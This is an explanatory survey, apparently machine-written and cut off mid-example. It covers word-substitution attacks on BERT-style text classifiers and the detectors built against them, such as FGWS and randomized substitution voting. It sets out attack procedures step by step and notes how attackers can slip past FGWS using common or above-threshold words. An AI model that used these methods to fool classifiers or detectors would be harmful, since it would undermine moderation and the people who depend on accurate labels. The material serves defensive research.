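# Detecting adversarial text from patterns of word substitution, and the datasets used to train the detectors

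## Word-substitution attacks and the task of detecting them

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam or ordinary mail, favourable or unfavourable reviews, and abusive or harmless comments. Some people try to change how a classifier labels their text without changing what it means to a human reader. Spammers have done this since the early 2000s, according to *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022).

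A word-substitution attack is a program that replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms, checks the classifier's output after each attempt, and stops once the label changes. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), cut the accuracy of one film-review classifier from 89.8% to 0.3% while changing about one word in twenty. Such attacks take little skill to run, because open-source libraries such as TextAttack include ready-made versions of the best-known ones.

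These programs follow set procedures that leave patterns in the altered text. The new words tend to be rarer than the ones they replace, to fit awkwardly in the sentence, or to have an implausibly large influence on the classifier's decision. A measurable pattern of this kind is a substitution signature, and a detector is a program that uses such evidence to judge whether an attack has altered a text.

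### What counts as an adversarial example

Call the classifier under attack the target model, and write F(x) for the label it gives to a text x. Write H(x) for the label a human reader would give. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if four things hold:

- F(x) = H(x): the target model was right about the original.
- F(x′) ≠ F(x): the alteration changes the model's label.
- H(x′) = H(x): the alteration leaves the human label alone.
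- Cᵢ(x, x′) = 1 for every constraint i: the two texts pass each test of similarity that the attack imposes.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, give nearly this definition, but their formula omits the third line and relies on the constraints to ensure that it holds. This is a fairly accurate description of practice, because attack programs run without a human judge. They check proxies instead, such as whether the new word is the same part of speech as the old one, or whether a sentence-comparison model scores the two texts as similar enough.

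The stand-ins sometimes fail. Asthana and colleagues give an example in which "the acting is amateurish" became "the acting is enthusiastic", so the model's new label is correct. It therefore helps to have a second term, "successful attack", for any altered text that changed the target model's label, whether or not the meaning stayed the same. The large collections used to train and compare detectors consist of successful attacks, only some of which are adversarial examples in the strict sense.

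### One attack, step by step

Jin and colleagues give this film review as an example: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The target model, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a text word by word), then switched its label from negative to positive. The words below come from their example, with probabilities invented to show the mechanism.

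The attack begins by ranking the words. It deletes each one in turn and records how far the probability of the current label falls:

I(w) = P(negative | x) − P(negative | x without w)

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. Deleting "contrived" lowers that to 0.62, so the word scores 0.28. "Totally" scores 0.15 and "situations" 0.09. If deleting a word changes the label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. It doesn't replace function words such as "the". Ranking words this way makes the attack much more effective. Jin and colleagues tested this on a film-review classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The classifier's accuracy was 11.5% when they used the ranking and 68.3% when they changed the same share of each text but picked the words at random.

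TextFooler then looks up as many as 50 candidate replacements for "contrived" among its neighbours in a word-vector space, which gives every word a list of numbers so that words of similar meaning lie close together. It keeps only candidates whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7.

TextFooler then removes candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word, or that make the whole sentence too different from the original, as measured by a separate sentence encoder. In the phrase "melrose place", it replaced "place" with "spot" when the sentence check was on and with "mise" when it was off. A highly ranked word can remain unchanged because none of its candidates passes the checks.

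Last, the attack substitutes each remaining candidate into the sentence and queries the model. If any candidate flips the label, the attack keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the original label and moves to the next word on the list. Here "engineered" might lower that probability from 0.90 to 0.71, "fully" to 0.57 and "circumstances" to 0.46. The probability of "positive" is then 0.54, so the label flips and the attack stops with three of twelve words changed. On reviews of this kind, about 20 words long, the real attack needed 126 queries on average.

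The attack program stops as soon as the model's label changes, so the finished text usually lies just past the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model switches labels. Several detectors benefit from this closeness to the boundary, but an attacker can remove that advantage by continuing to substitute words after the label changes.

Most attacks in the literature follow the same loop. TextAttack builds them from four interchangeable parts: a goal (here, to cause any wrong label), a transformation that proposes new words, constraints that reject some of them, and a search method for choosing what to try first. The attacks differ most in the transformation.

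### Where the replacement words come from

The oldest of the main sources is a dictionary. PWWS, introduced by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. For each word, it first finds the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then orders the words by the size of that drop multiplied by the word's saliency, which is how much the probability falls when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. PWWS rescales the saliencies in a text so that they sum to one. For names, it instead swaps a place for another place, or a person for another person, choosing a name that is common in texts of other classes.

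One PWWS example shows that replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can flip a model's prediction but can also change the meaning of the text. The model rated a review that called a film "funny as hell" positive with 96.72% confidence. After PWWS changed "funny" to "laughable", the model rated the review negative with 74.78% confidence. WordNet lists the two words together, but a reader would hear some contempt in "laughable", so the model's new rating is partly reasonable.

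TF-adj, a variant of TextFooler, also draws its substitutes from word vectors but sets stricter limits on similarity and grammar. As a result, fewer of its attacks succeed, but the successful ones are harder to notice.

A masked language model is trained to fill in hidden words from their context, so its substitutes depend on the surrounding sentence, unlike those from a dictionary or a fixed table of word vectors. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the target word, uses BERT to generate 50 candidate replacements, and filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity. The filter is needed because a word can fit the context and still change the meaning, as "bad" does when it replaces "good" in "the food was good". Other versions of BAE insert words as well as replacing them.

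BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues introduced in *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), uses BERT to predict replacements for a word while leaving that word visible in the sentence. They reason that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", BERT has no basis for favouring "cat" over "dog", whereas leaving it visible brings the predictions closer to the original meaning. For sentiment tasks, they also use a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms. The attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words. TextFooler reduced it to 6.6% but changed 12.8% of the words.

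How easily a detector can spot a substitution depends on where the attack gets its replacement words. Garg and Ramakrishnan ran several attacks on the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises." TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", which almost any check of word choice would catch. The replacement-only version of BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", which is only slightly odd. Human judges also found BAE's output more natural, rating it 3.91 out of 5 on one set of reviews, compared with 3.17 for TextFooler's and 4.26 for the original texts.

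A more fluent attack can be weaker, though. Against a BERT classifier of short film reviews, the replacement-only version of BAE reduced accuracy to 44.1%, while TextFooler reduced it to 30.7%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words proposed by BERT have little effect on a classifier fine-tuned from the same BERT model.

### Why misspellings are a different problem

Other attacks alter letters. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, which picks out the important words in much the same way and then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts characters, for example changing "artist" to "artsit". A person overlooks the error, but a classifier with a fixed vocabulary treats "artsit" as an unknown word and loses the evidence the original word supplied.

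Such an attack leaves a string that no dictionary contains, so a spelling checker can find it, and often repair it, without using synonyms, context or the target model. Gao and colleagues ran an automatic spelling corrector on the input to a news classifier whose normal accuracy was 88.5%. After attacks that inserted one letter into each chosen word, the corrector raised accuracy from 12.3% to 82.1%. When the attacks deleted two letters per word, it raised accuracy only from 14.3% to 33.7%, not far above the 25% expected by chance with four categories.

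Misspelling attacks are a separate problem, but not a trivial one. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, showed that one well-chosen character edit per sentence reduced a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. They trained a network to guess the intended word from its letters and the neighbouring words, and placing this network before the classifier restored accuracy to 75%. This defence does not carry over to word substitution, because a substitute such as "engineered" is already spelled correctly.

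### Detecting attacks or hardening the classifier

An alternative to detecting word substitutions is to train the target model to resist them. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compares eight training methods for doing this. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, an ordinary BERT classifier scored 91.5% on clean (unaltered) text and 6.6% under the TextFooler attack. PGD, a form of adversarial training that exposes the model to worst-case shifts of its word vectors, raised the score under attack to only 8.7%. Wang and Lin's own method, TTSO++, which adjusts the model's confidence during training, raised it to 43.3% with no loss on clean text.

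Slow training used to be a standard complaint against robust training methods, and it still applies to adversarial training. With a classifier based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the three adversarial training methods took roughly 2 to 10 times as long as normal training, while TTSO++ took about 1.1 times as long. Even with the best method in the comparison, more than half of the attacked sentences got the wrong label, and its 43.3% accuracy was measured against only one attack at its default settings. A guarantee would require certified robustness, a proof that no swap from a permitted set can change the label. Researchers are still working on methods for that, including *S-GBT* (2026).

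Detection also serves a purpose that robustness does not. Yoo and colleagues point to companies that classify reviews to learn what customers think. An attacker's review does not express a customer's honest opinion, so such a company gains nothing from labelling it correctly and would rather discard it. Asthana and colleagues add that many attackers will use whatever public tool is most convenient, so recognising the tool can help a defender trace a campaign of abuse or misinformation.

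However, a long-standing concern is that a detector is itself a model that an attacker could fool. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that, in image recognition, an attacker could defeat a detector with only partial knowledge of it, and Yoo and colleagues cite that result. Tests on fixed, pre-made attacks therefore give an upper estimate of how well a detector would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

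### Three kinds of evidence

A detector can find some evidence of substitution in the text alone, without access to the target model. It can check how common each word is in ordinary writing, or use a language model to measure how surprising the whole passage is (its perplexity). These methods work well on awkward text such as "citations disparate revel" but badly on fluent text such as "offers enough delights".

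A second source is how the target model's output changes when the detector deletes, hides or replaces some words and runs the model again. In a clean review, several words usually support the label, so altering one of them changes the probability only a little. An attacked review often depends on the words the attack inserted, and replacing those can restore the original label. The procedure resembles the attacker's ranking step, run in the opposite direction. It requires only black-box access (submitting texts and reading the outputs), but it needs extra queries for every text examined.

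The third kind lies inside the target model. Before it produces a label, a BERT classifier converts the text into a list of 768 numbers, called its internal representation. The representations of clean texts in the same class tend to cluster, while those of attacked texts tend to fall outside or between the clusters. A detector can fit a statistical model of the clusters to clean training data and flag texts that are improbable under that model. This requires white-box access, the ability to read the target model's internals. The detector is also specific to the classifier it was fitted to, so it must be refitted if the classifier is retrained.

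Descriptions of these methods often fail to distinguish the first two kinds. Many detectors that seem to rely on a signature in the text use the text only to find suspect words, then decide from how the model's output changes. The clearest example is frequency-guided word substitution, which replaces rare words with more common synonyms and runs the target model on both versions. It flags the text if the model's confidence in its original label falls far enough after the replacement.

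A critic can fill a review with rare words without setting off such a detector, as long as the model's confidence holds when common words replace them. The detector can miss an attack in two ways. The inserted words may be too common for it to flag, or the model may still give the wrong label after the detector replaces them. These failures need different fixes, but reports of missed attacks seldom distinguish between them.

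A detector can use all three sources together. The baseline that Asthana and colleagues trained combines properties of the text, the outputs of language models and properties of the target model.

### How to read a detector's score

Most detectors score each text and flag those above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked texts flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean texts flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Yoo and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 10% and compare true positive rates.

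Precision is the share of flags that are right. F1 combines precision with the true positive rate (under its other name, recall) by taking their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. When a test has as many attacked texts as clean ones and the false positive rate is 10%, F1 follows directly from the true positive rate t:

F1 = 2t / (t + 1.1)

A detector that catches 90% of attacks has an F1 of 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90. One that catches every attack has an F1 of 2 / 2.1, or about 0.952, the highest possible score. F1 in this setting depends only on the true positive rate, so a table that lists both gives the same information twice.

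Yoo and colleagues define their true positive rate in words that describe precision. But with equal classes and a false positive rate of 10%, precision cannot exceed 1 / 1.1, or 90.9%, and they report values as high as 98.9%, so the numbers must be true positive rates in the usual sense. Two of their F1 scores for attacks by TF-adj, 95.4 and 95.9, are above the F1 ceiling for the same conditions, so those two tests cannot have had both equal classes and a false positive rate of exactly 10%.

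AUC doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. In one test by Yoo and colleagues, with PWWS attacks on short film reviews, their density-based detector and the word-frequency detector had nearly the same AUC (0.866 and 0.867). At a 10% false positive rate, however, the density-based detector caught 54.3% of the attacks and the word-frequency detector caught 79.9%.

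All of these figures usually come from test sets in which attacks are plentiful. Take a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 10% false positive rate, and move it from an evenly balanced test to a stream of 1,000 texts of which 1% are attacks:

| | 1,000 attacked, 1,000 clean | 10 attacked, 990 clean |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 900 | 9 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 99 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.08 |
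| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The detector and its AUC are unchanged, but eleven out of every twelve flags now fall on innocent writers. For half of the flags in the second column to be correct, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.9% while the detector still caught nine in ten attacks. A company that only wants an average of its reviews might tolerate losing a tenth of the honest ones, provided the losses are not skewed towards one opinion, but a forum that suspends people because of a flag could not tolerate that error rate.

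## Frequency-guided word substitutions: detecting attacks by their rare words

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2021) showed in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that several attacks consistently replace common words with rarer ones, such as "funny" with "laughable". They used this pattern to build a detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), which later researchers adopted as a standard baseline. FGWS does well against attacks that take their words from a thesaurus, but much worse against BAE, which takes them from a language model.

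### How much rarer the new words are

Mozes and colleagues ran four attacks on 2,000 IMDb film reviews and the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2. The attacks were PWWS, Genetic, and two simple baselines called Random and Prioritized. Genetic keeps a population of altered texts and breeds new ones from those that mislead the target model most. Random replaces randomly chosen words with random WordNet synonyms. Prioritized also chooses words at random, but replaces each with the synonym that most changes the model's confidence in the true label.

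They then looked up how often each removed word and each inserted word occurs in the target model's training data. Mozes and colleagues define the log frequency of a word w in their 2020 preprint as

φ(w) = ln(1 + number of occurrences of w)

so a word that the training data do not contain scores 0. When PWWS attacked a RoBERTa classifier on IMDb, the mean was 6.9 for the words it removed and 4.4 for the words it put in. Undoing the logarithm gives about 990 occurrences for a typical removed word and 80 for a typical inserted one, a twelvefold drop.

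The other attacks on RoBERTa left the same pattern:

| Dataset | Attack | Removed words | Inserted words | Effect size | Effect size without unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Prioritized | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | Random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Prioritized | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
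| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their typical spread. By convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. The last column leaves out inserted words that never occur in the training data, because a few of those could produce a large average drop on their own.

That exclusion changes little on IMDb but removes more than half of the effect on SST-2, where many of the inserted words never appear in the training data. Genetic's inserted words have an average score of 1.9 on SST-2, but 3.6 if only words found in the training data are counted. Since unseen words score 0, nearly half of the inserted words (1 − 1.9/3.6, or 47%) must have been unseen. The same calculation gives 12% for PWWS on IMDb. SST-2 has a training vocabulary of about 14,000 words, against 65,000 for IMDb,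 so attacks on it insert unseen words far more often.

Mozes and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the two mean frequencies differ and if they do not. Statisticians call a factor above 100 extreme evidence for a difference. Every comparison here exceeded 10⁵⁵, and PWWS against RoBERTa on IMDb exceeded 10⁵¹⁸². But a Bayes factor grows with the number of words compared, so a large factor can accompany a modest difference. The smallest factor, for Genetic on SST-2 without unseen words, came with an effect size of only 0.4. The difference is certainly real, but its size matters more for recognising a single attacked text.

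### Why attacks insert rare words

None of the four attacks looks for rare words. The drop in word frequency is largest for Random, which makes its substitutions without using the target model, so most of the drop probably comes from the thesaurus. An ordinary word has many synonyms, and most of them are rarer. Figures in the preprint, which used BERT instead of RoBERTa, support this. The IMDb words that PWWS was allowed to replace had a mean log frequency of 6.5, and those it did replace had a mean of 6.9. PWWS therefore replaced slightly more common words than average, but most of the drop came from the rarity of the substitutes.

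In the preprint, Mozes and colleagues also test whether rarity alone is enough to fool a classifier. Their attack picks random words, up to a fifth of the text, and replaces each with its rarest available substitute. It changed BERT's label on 17% of the IMDb reviews that BERT had classified correctly, compared with 5% for Random. A second version, which kept only the swaps that lowered BERT's confidence in the true label, succeeded on 55%. Using rare words therefore makes an attack more effective, but selecting the right swaps matters more.

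These figures can't be used directly for detection, because they compare an attacked text with its original and the defender has only the attacked text. Clean writing also contains many rare words, especially names. FGWS therefore uses rarity only to choose which words to test, then classifies the text by how the target model's output changes when those words are replaced.

### The algorithm

FGWS takes a text X and produces a second version, X′, with commoner words.

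1. It collects the rare words of the text, those whose log frequency is below a threshold δ: X_E = {x in X : φ(x) < δ}.
2. For each rare word x it gathers a set of candidates S(x). These are the word's WordNet synonyms and its K nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. K is 6 for IMDb and 8 for SST-2, which is the average number of WordNet synonyms per word in each dataset's validation texts.
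3. It picks the candidate that is most frequent in the training data, x′ = argmax φ(w) over all w in S(x). If φ(x′) > φ(x), it puts x′ in place of x. Otherwise it leaves x alone.
4. It runs the target model on both versions. If y is the label the model gives to X, and f(X)_y is the probability it assigns to that label, FGWS flags the text when f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

The defender needs only two queries to the target model per text, plus a table of word counts from the model's training data. Whoever trained the model has those counts, but a customer who rents access to it may not. The word lookups also take time. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed FGWS at 78 seconds for 2,444 news texts, which the target model alone classified in 9 seconds.

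Both thresholds need tuning. For δ, Mozes and colleagues tried every tenth percentile of the log frequencies of replaceable words in the training data, and kept the value that worked best on validation texts attacked with Prioritized. In the preprint, detection tended to improve as δ rose, but got noticeably worse at the 100th percentile, where FGWS may replace even the most common words. Mozes and colleagues then set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts. FGWS has no model of its own to train, but it needs some attacked texts to set δ.

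### From "smart sweet" to "impertinent odoriferous" and back

RoBERTa rated the SST-2 sentence "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous". WordNet lists both replacements as synonyms, because a smart reply can be impertinent and a sweet smell is odoriferous, but neither sense fits a film review. RoBERTa rated the altered sentence negative with 56.3% confidence.

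Both new words fell below FGWS's frequency threshold, so it replaced each with the most frequent candidate among that word's synonyms and neighbours. The replacements, "smart" and "sweet", restored the original sentence exactly, and RoBERTa again classified it as positive, with a probability of 99.9%. The probability of the suspect label, negative, fell by 0.562, from 0.563 to about 0.001.

The repair worked so well because synonymy in WordNet runs in both directions. If WordNet lists "impertinent" as a synonym of "smart", it also lists "smart" as a synonym of "impertinent", so the original word is among the candidates whenever the attacker also used WordNet. The original word also tends to be the most common candidate, for the same reason that the substitute was rare.

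FGWS can succeed without finding the original word. The Genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", which changed RoBERTa's prediction from negative to positive with 88.7% confidence. FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the prediction returned to negative with 91.3% confidence.

The same procedure can damage clean text. In one SST-2 sentence about a skating video, FGWS replaced "tony hawk" with "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" with "new sea music", and RoBERTa's label changed from negative to positive. In a clean IMDb review, FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree" just before "recommend this dvd", along with some other words, and the prediction changed from 99.4% positive to 50.1% negative. The GloVe neighbours are a likely source of such errors, because they are words that appear in similar contexts, and words of opposite meaning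 often do.

### Results against RoBERTa

| Attack | IMDb: share caught | IMDb: F1 | SST-2: share caught | SST-2: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.5% | 86.6 | 61.3% | 71.0 |
| Prioritized | 92.0% | 91.4 | 74.7% | 80.3 |
| Genetic | 81.5% | 85.4 | 57.0% | 67.7 |
| PWWS | 76.4% | 82.3 | 65.6% | 74.2 |

The false positive rate was 9.3% on IMDb and 11.4% on SST-2. In six of the eight tests, FGWS had a higher F1 than DISP, an earlier and more complicated detector built from two BERT models.

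The score usually quoted for FGWS, 91.4, was measured against Prioritized, the attack Mozes and colleagues used to tune δ. The best score on SST-2 is also against Prioritized. The tuning and test texts were different, so this isn't testing on the training data, but the scores against PWWS and Genetic are a fairer guide to attacks that the defender has not prepared for. Even those two attacks resemble Prioritized in using synonyms, and PWWS takes them from WordNet, as Prioritized does.

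Results on SST-2 are worse for every attack. Its sentences are about a tenth as long as the IMDb reviews, so each word has more effect on the model's prediction. When FGWS replaces two or three words of a clean sentence, as it did in the Tony Hawk example, the model's confidence can change as much as it does for an attacked sentence. Keeping false alarms near 10% then probably requires a higher γ, which causes FGWS to miss more attacks.

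Mozes and colleagues also tested FGWS with γ set for stricter false positive rates of 1% and 5%. It caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of attacks on IMDb and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the false positive rate. If it catches a third of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, then in a stream of 1,000 texts with ten attacks, it would flag about three attacks and ten texts by innocent writers.

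### Repairing the text, and what it costs

A defender could also use X′ as a repaired input and have the target model classify it. On IMDb, PWWS cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 93.4% to 41.0%, and FGWS raised it back to 75.4%. On SST-2, Genetic cut it from 94.9% to 40.8%, and FGWS raised it only to 61.7%.

Repairing every text in this way also rewrites the clean ones. Across the three target models (RoBERTa and two older kinds of network, a CNN and an LSTM), the effect on accuracy for clean IMDb reviews ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 1.0. On SST-2, the models lost between 1.8 and 2.9 points. The preprint found a larger loss for BERT on SST-2, from 92.2% to 87.5%, with a wider set of candidates. A defender who uses FGWS only to flag texts can avoid this loss by keeping the original wording of unflagged texts, and the main drawback is then false alarms.

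### Does frequency do the work?

Replacing odd words with related ones might restore the label even if frequency doesn't guide the choice. To test this, Mozes and colleagues built a simpler detector, naive word substitutions (NWS), which replaces only words absent from the training data, each with a random related word that does appear there. They compared NWS with the frequency-guided method on attacks against the CNN and the LSTM.

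FGWS restored more of the lost accuracy than NWS in all sixteen tests and had the higher F1 in fourteen. The gap was widest on the long reviews in IMDb, where FGWS scored 83.9 and NWS 45.4 against PWWS attacks on the CNN. NWS had the higher F1 only against Random attacks on SST-2, where unseen words are common. It scored 71.4 to FGWS's 69.2 with the CNN, and 69.2 to 62.2 with the LSTM.

However, FGWS differs from NWS in two ways. It also replaces rare words that the model has seen, and it picks the most common candidate, whereas NWS picks one at random. The results show that looking only for unseen words misses many attacks, but they don't isolate how much picking the most common candidate adds.

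NWS also has an advantage when attacks are rare, which F1 on a balanced test does not show. In the preprint, where both methods flagged a text only if the label changed, NWS caught 29.6% of PWWS attacks on BERT with IMDb and flagged 0.2% of clean reviews. FGWS caught 63.8% and flagged 1.3%. If one text in a hundred is an attack, about 60% of NWS flags would be right, but only about a third of FGWS flags. The 60% is a rough estimate, because 0.2% is only a handful of reviews in a test of this size. Still, a forum that has to justify each flag might prefer NWS, although it is the cruder method.

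### When the new words are common

FGWS depends on the attacker inserting a rare word that has a common near-synonym. BAE's substitutes often meet neither condition. BAE chooses them from the words that BERT rates as likely in a given position, and these are often common.

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, measured the result while comparing FGWS with their own detector. They tuned δ on PWWS attacks and left it unchanged for the other tests. They attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and used equal numbers of clean and attacked texts in each test.

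| Dataset | PWWS: F1 | PWWS: share caught | BAE: F1 | BAE: share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 89.5 | 82.7% | 65.6 | 50.2% |
| AG News | 89.5 | 84.6% | 55.8 | 44.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 78.9 | 67.8% | 29.4 | 18.5% |

(For BAE on IMDb, Mosca and colleagues give the share caught as 50.2% in one place and 55.2% in another.)

All three BAE scores are below 66.7, the F1 of a rule that flags every text in a balanced test. This is partly because F1 doesn't count clean texts correctly left unflagged. FGWS still separates attacked texts from clean ones to some extent on IMDb, but on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film reviews, it misses more than four in five attacks.

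Tuning on the wrong attack explains only part of this. Even when Yoo and colleagues tuned δ separately for each attack, FGWS caught 62.1% of BAE attacks on a BERT classifier with IMDb at a 10% false positive rate, compared with 88.2% of PWWS attacks. Zhu and colleagues reran the comparison on the same collection of attacks and found an AUC of about 0.91 for PWWS on each of three datasets, and between 0.70 and 0.72 for BAE. FGWS also does worse against TF-adj, with AUCs from 0.73 to 0.82, and TF-adj uses word vectors, so an attack can weaken the signature without a language model.

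BAE's words are still rarer on average than the ones they replace. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) found a mean drop on IMDb of 2.0 log units for BAE and 2.5 for TextFooler, compared with 0.6 for swaps people made by hand. BAE and TextFooler differ more in spread, with standard deviations of 4.0 and 2.6. If the drops followed a normal distribution, about 31% of BAE's swaps would insert a word at least as common as the original, against 17% of TextFooler's. FGWS will often leave these words unchanged because their frequency is above δ.

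FGWS can also fail on a rare word from BAE, because it searches for synonyms of the inserted word and the original is often not one of them. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 7 whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Word pairs from PWWS averaged 3.83, while those from BAE averaged 1.64, and none of the 100 BAE pairs scored above 5. Hauser and colleagues attribute BAE's low scores to candidates that fit the context but don't preserve the meaning.

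BAE's change of "many" to "enough" in "This movie offers many delights and surprises" illustrates both problems. "Enough" is too common for FGWS to flag. If FGWS did look it up in a thesaurus, it would find "sufficient", which leaves the sentence just as lukewarm.

Counting pairs of neighbouring words might recover some of the lost signal. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied six attacks on three kinds of target model. They found that 91.3% of the attacked texts had a lower average word frequency than their originals, and 93.5% had a lower average frequency of word pairs. In one example, an attack changed "impressed by this tired retread" to "stunning by this tired retread". "Stunning" was more common in the training data than "impressed" (22 occurrences to 6), but neither of the pairs it formed with its neighbours occurred there. The overall gain is small, though, and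 all six attacks took their candidate words from WordNet, HowNet (another lexical database) or word vectors rather than from a language model. BAE uses a language model to pick words that suit their neighbours, so its pairs may be less unusual.

### Attacks restricted to equally frequent words

An attacker who knows about FGWS could avoid rare words. Mozes and colleagues raise this limitation and describe a preliminary test that limited their attacks to substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced. The restriction left the attacks with fewer candidates and had "a substantial effect on attack performance". They give no figures and say they left open whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeeded.

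Their reply has some merit, since a detector that forces attackers to use a weaker attack is still useful. But to escape FGWS, an attacker doesn't need a new word as common as the original, only one whose frequency stays above δ. In one IMDb review, Genetic changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", and RoBERTa's label flipped from negative to positive. "Ancient" is about twenty times rarer than "old", with a log frequency of 5.06 compared with 8.03. It still occurs some 160 times in the training data, which was probably enough to put it above the threshold. FGWS changed nothing in the review and missed the attack.

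An attacker can also get common words from a language model. BAE, which takes its words from BERT, fooled a BERT classifier on only 14% of AG News texts and 32% of Yelp reviews in tests by Hauser and colleagues, compared with 85% and 90% for TextFooler, which uses word vectors. BERT-Attack, which also takes its words from BERT, succeeded on 79% and 93%. One large difference between the two BERT-based attacks is that BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack accepts 0.2. An attacker who uses a language model can therefore succeed about as often as one who uses word vectors, but with some loss of meaning. Crowdworkers who saw the swaps in context rated BERT-Attack's an average of 2.55 out of 7 for preserving the meaning, and TextFooler's 3.47.

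## Replacing words at random and taking a vote

FGWS tests only rare words, so it fails when the attacker's words are common. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) presents a method, RS&V, that does not have to guess which words are suspect. RS&V makes many copies of a text and replaces words at random in each. It flags the text if the copies, taken together, get a different label from the original. A later method, VoteTRANS, changes one word at a time.

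### Why random changes can undo an attack

Wang and colleagues describe an attack as a sequence of word replacements that influence one another and together mislead the model. Replacing words at random should break up this combination, but a clean text should keep its label because synonyms of its words mostly support that label.

To test this, they ran TextFooler on 1,000 AG News texts that a CNN had classified correctly. They then replaced 40% of the words in each text with an "unknown" marker. Accuracy on the clean versions stayed above 90%, and the CNN classified about half of the attacked versions correctly again. Using random synonyms instead of the marker improved both results.

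The swaps partly depend on one another because of how the attacks run. TextFooler and PWWS stop once the label flips, so undoing only the last swap restores the original label.

But the masking test doesn't show that the swaps have to work together. If an attack relied on one decisive word, masking 40% of the text would hit that word 40% of the time and give a similar result. One-word attacks are common. Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *CHECKHARD*, found that PWWS changed only one word in 49.7% of its successful attacks on a CNN with SST-2, and in 35.9% with IMDb. Interaction between swaps can't explain why random replacement works on those texts. A simpler explanation that covers all the attacked texts is that they sit close to the decision boundary, so many kinds of change will push them back.

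### The procedure

RS&V takes a text of n words and works as follows.

1. It sets aside the most frequent words in the target model's training data (the top 2% on AG News) and never replaces them. Replacing words such as "the" did nothing against attacks and harmed the classification of clean texts.
2. For each remaining word, it collects synonyms from WordNet and up to six neighbours from a version of the GloVe word vectors adjusted to keep words of opposite meaning apart.
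3. It makes k copies of the text. In each copy it picks n·p words at random and replaces each with a random synonym. Wang and colleagues use k = 25, with p = 60% for short texts and 80% for IMDb reviews.
4. It runs the target model on every copy and adds up the logits, the model's raw scores for each class before it converts them to probabilities. The class with the highest total is the voted label.
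5. It flags the text if the voted label differs from the label the model gives to the text itself. The voted label then serves as the correction.

This takes 26 queries to the target model, however long the text is. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) had already built an ensemble from random synonym replacements, but used it to prove that no permitted swap could change the ensemble's label. RS&V detects adversarial text by comparing the ensemble's label with the model's label for the input text.

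### A small vote

One AG News item reported a security flaw in tabbed browsing, and the CNN labelled it "Sci/Tech" with 99.0% confidence. TextFooler changed "browsing flaws" to "searches mistakes", "features" to "hallmarks" and "flaw" to "weakness", among other swaps. The CNN then labelled the item "World" with 54.2% confidence.

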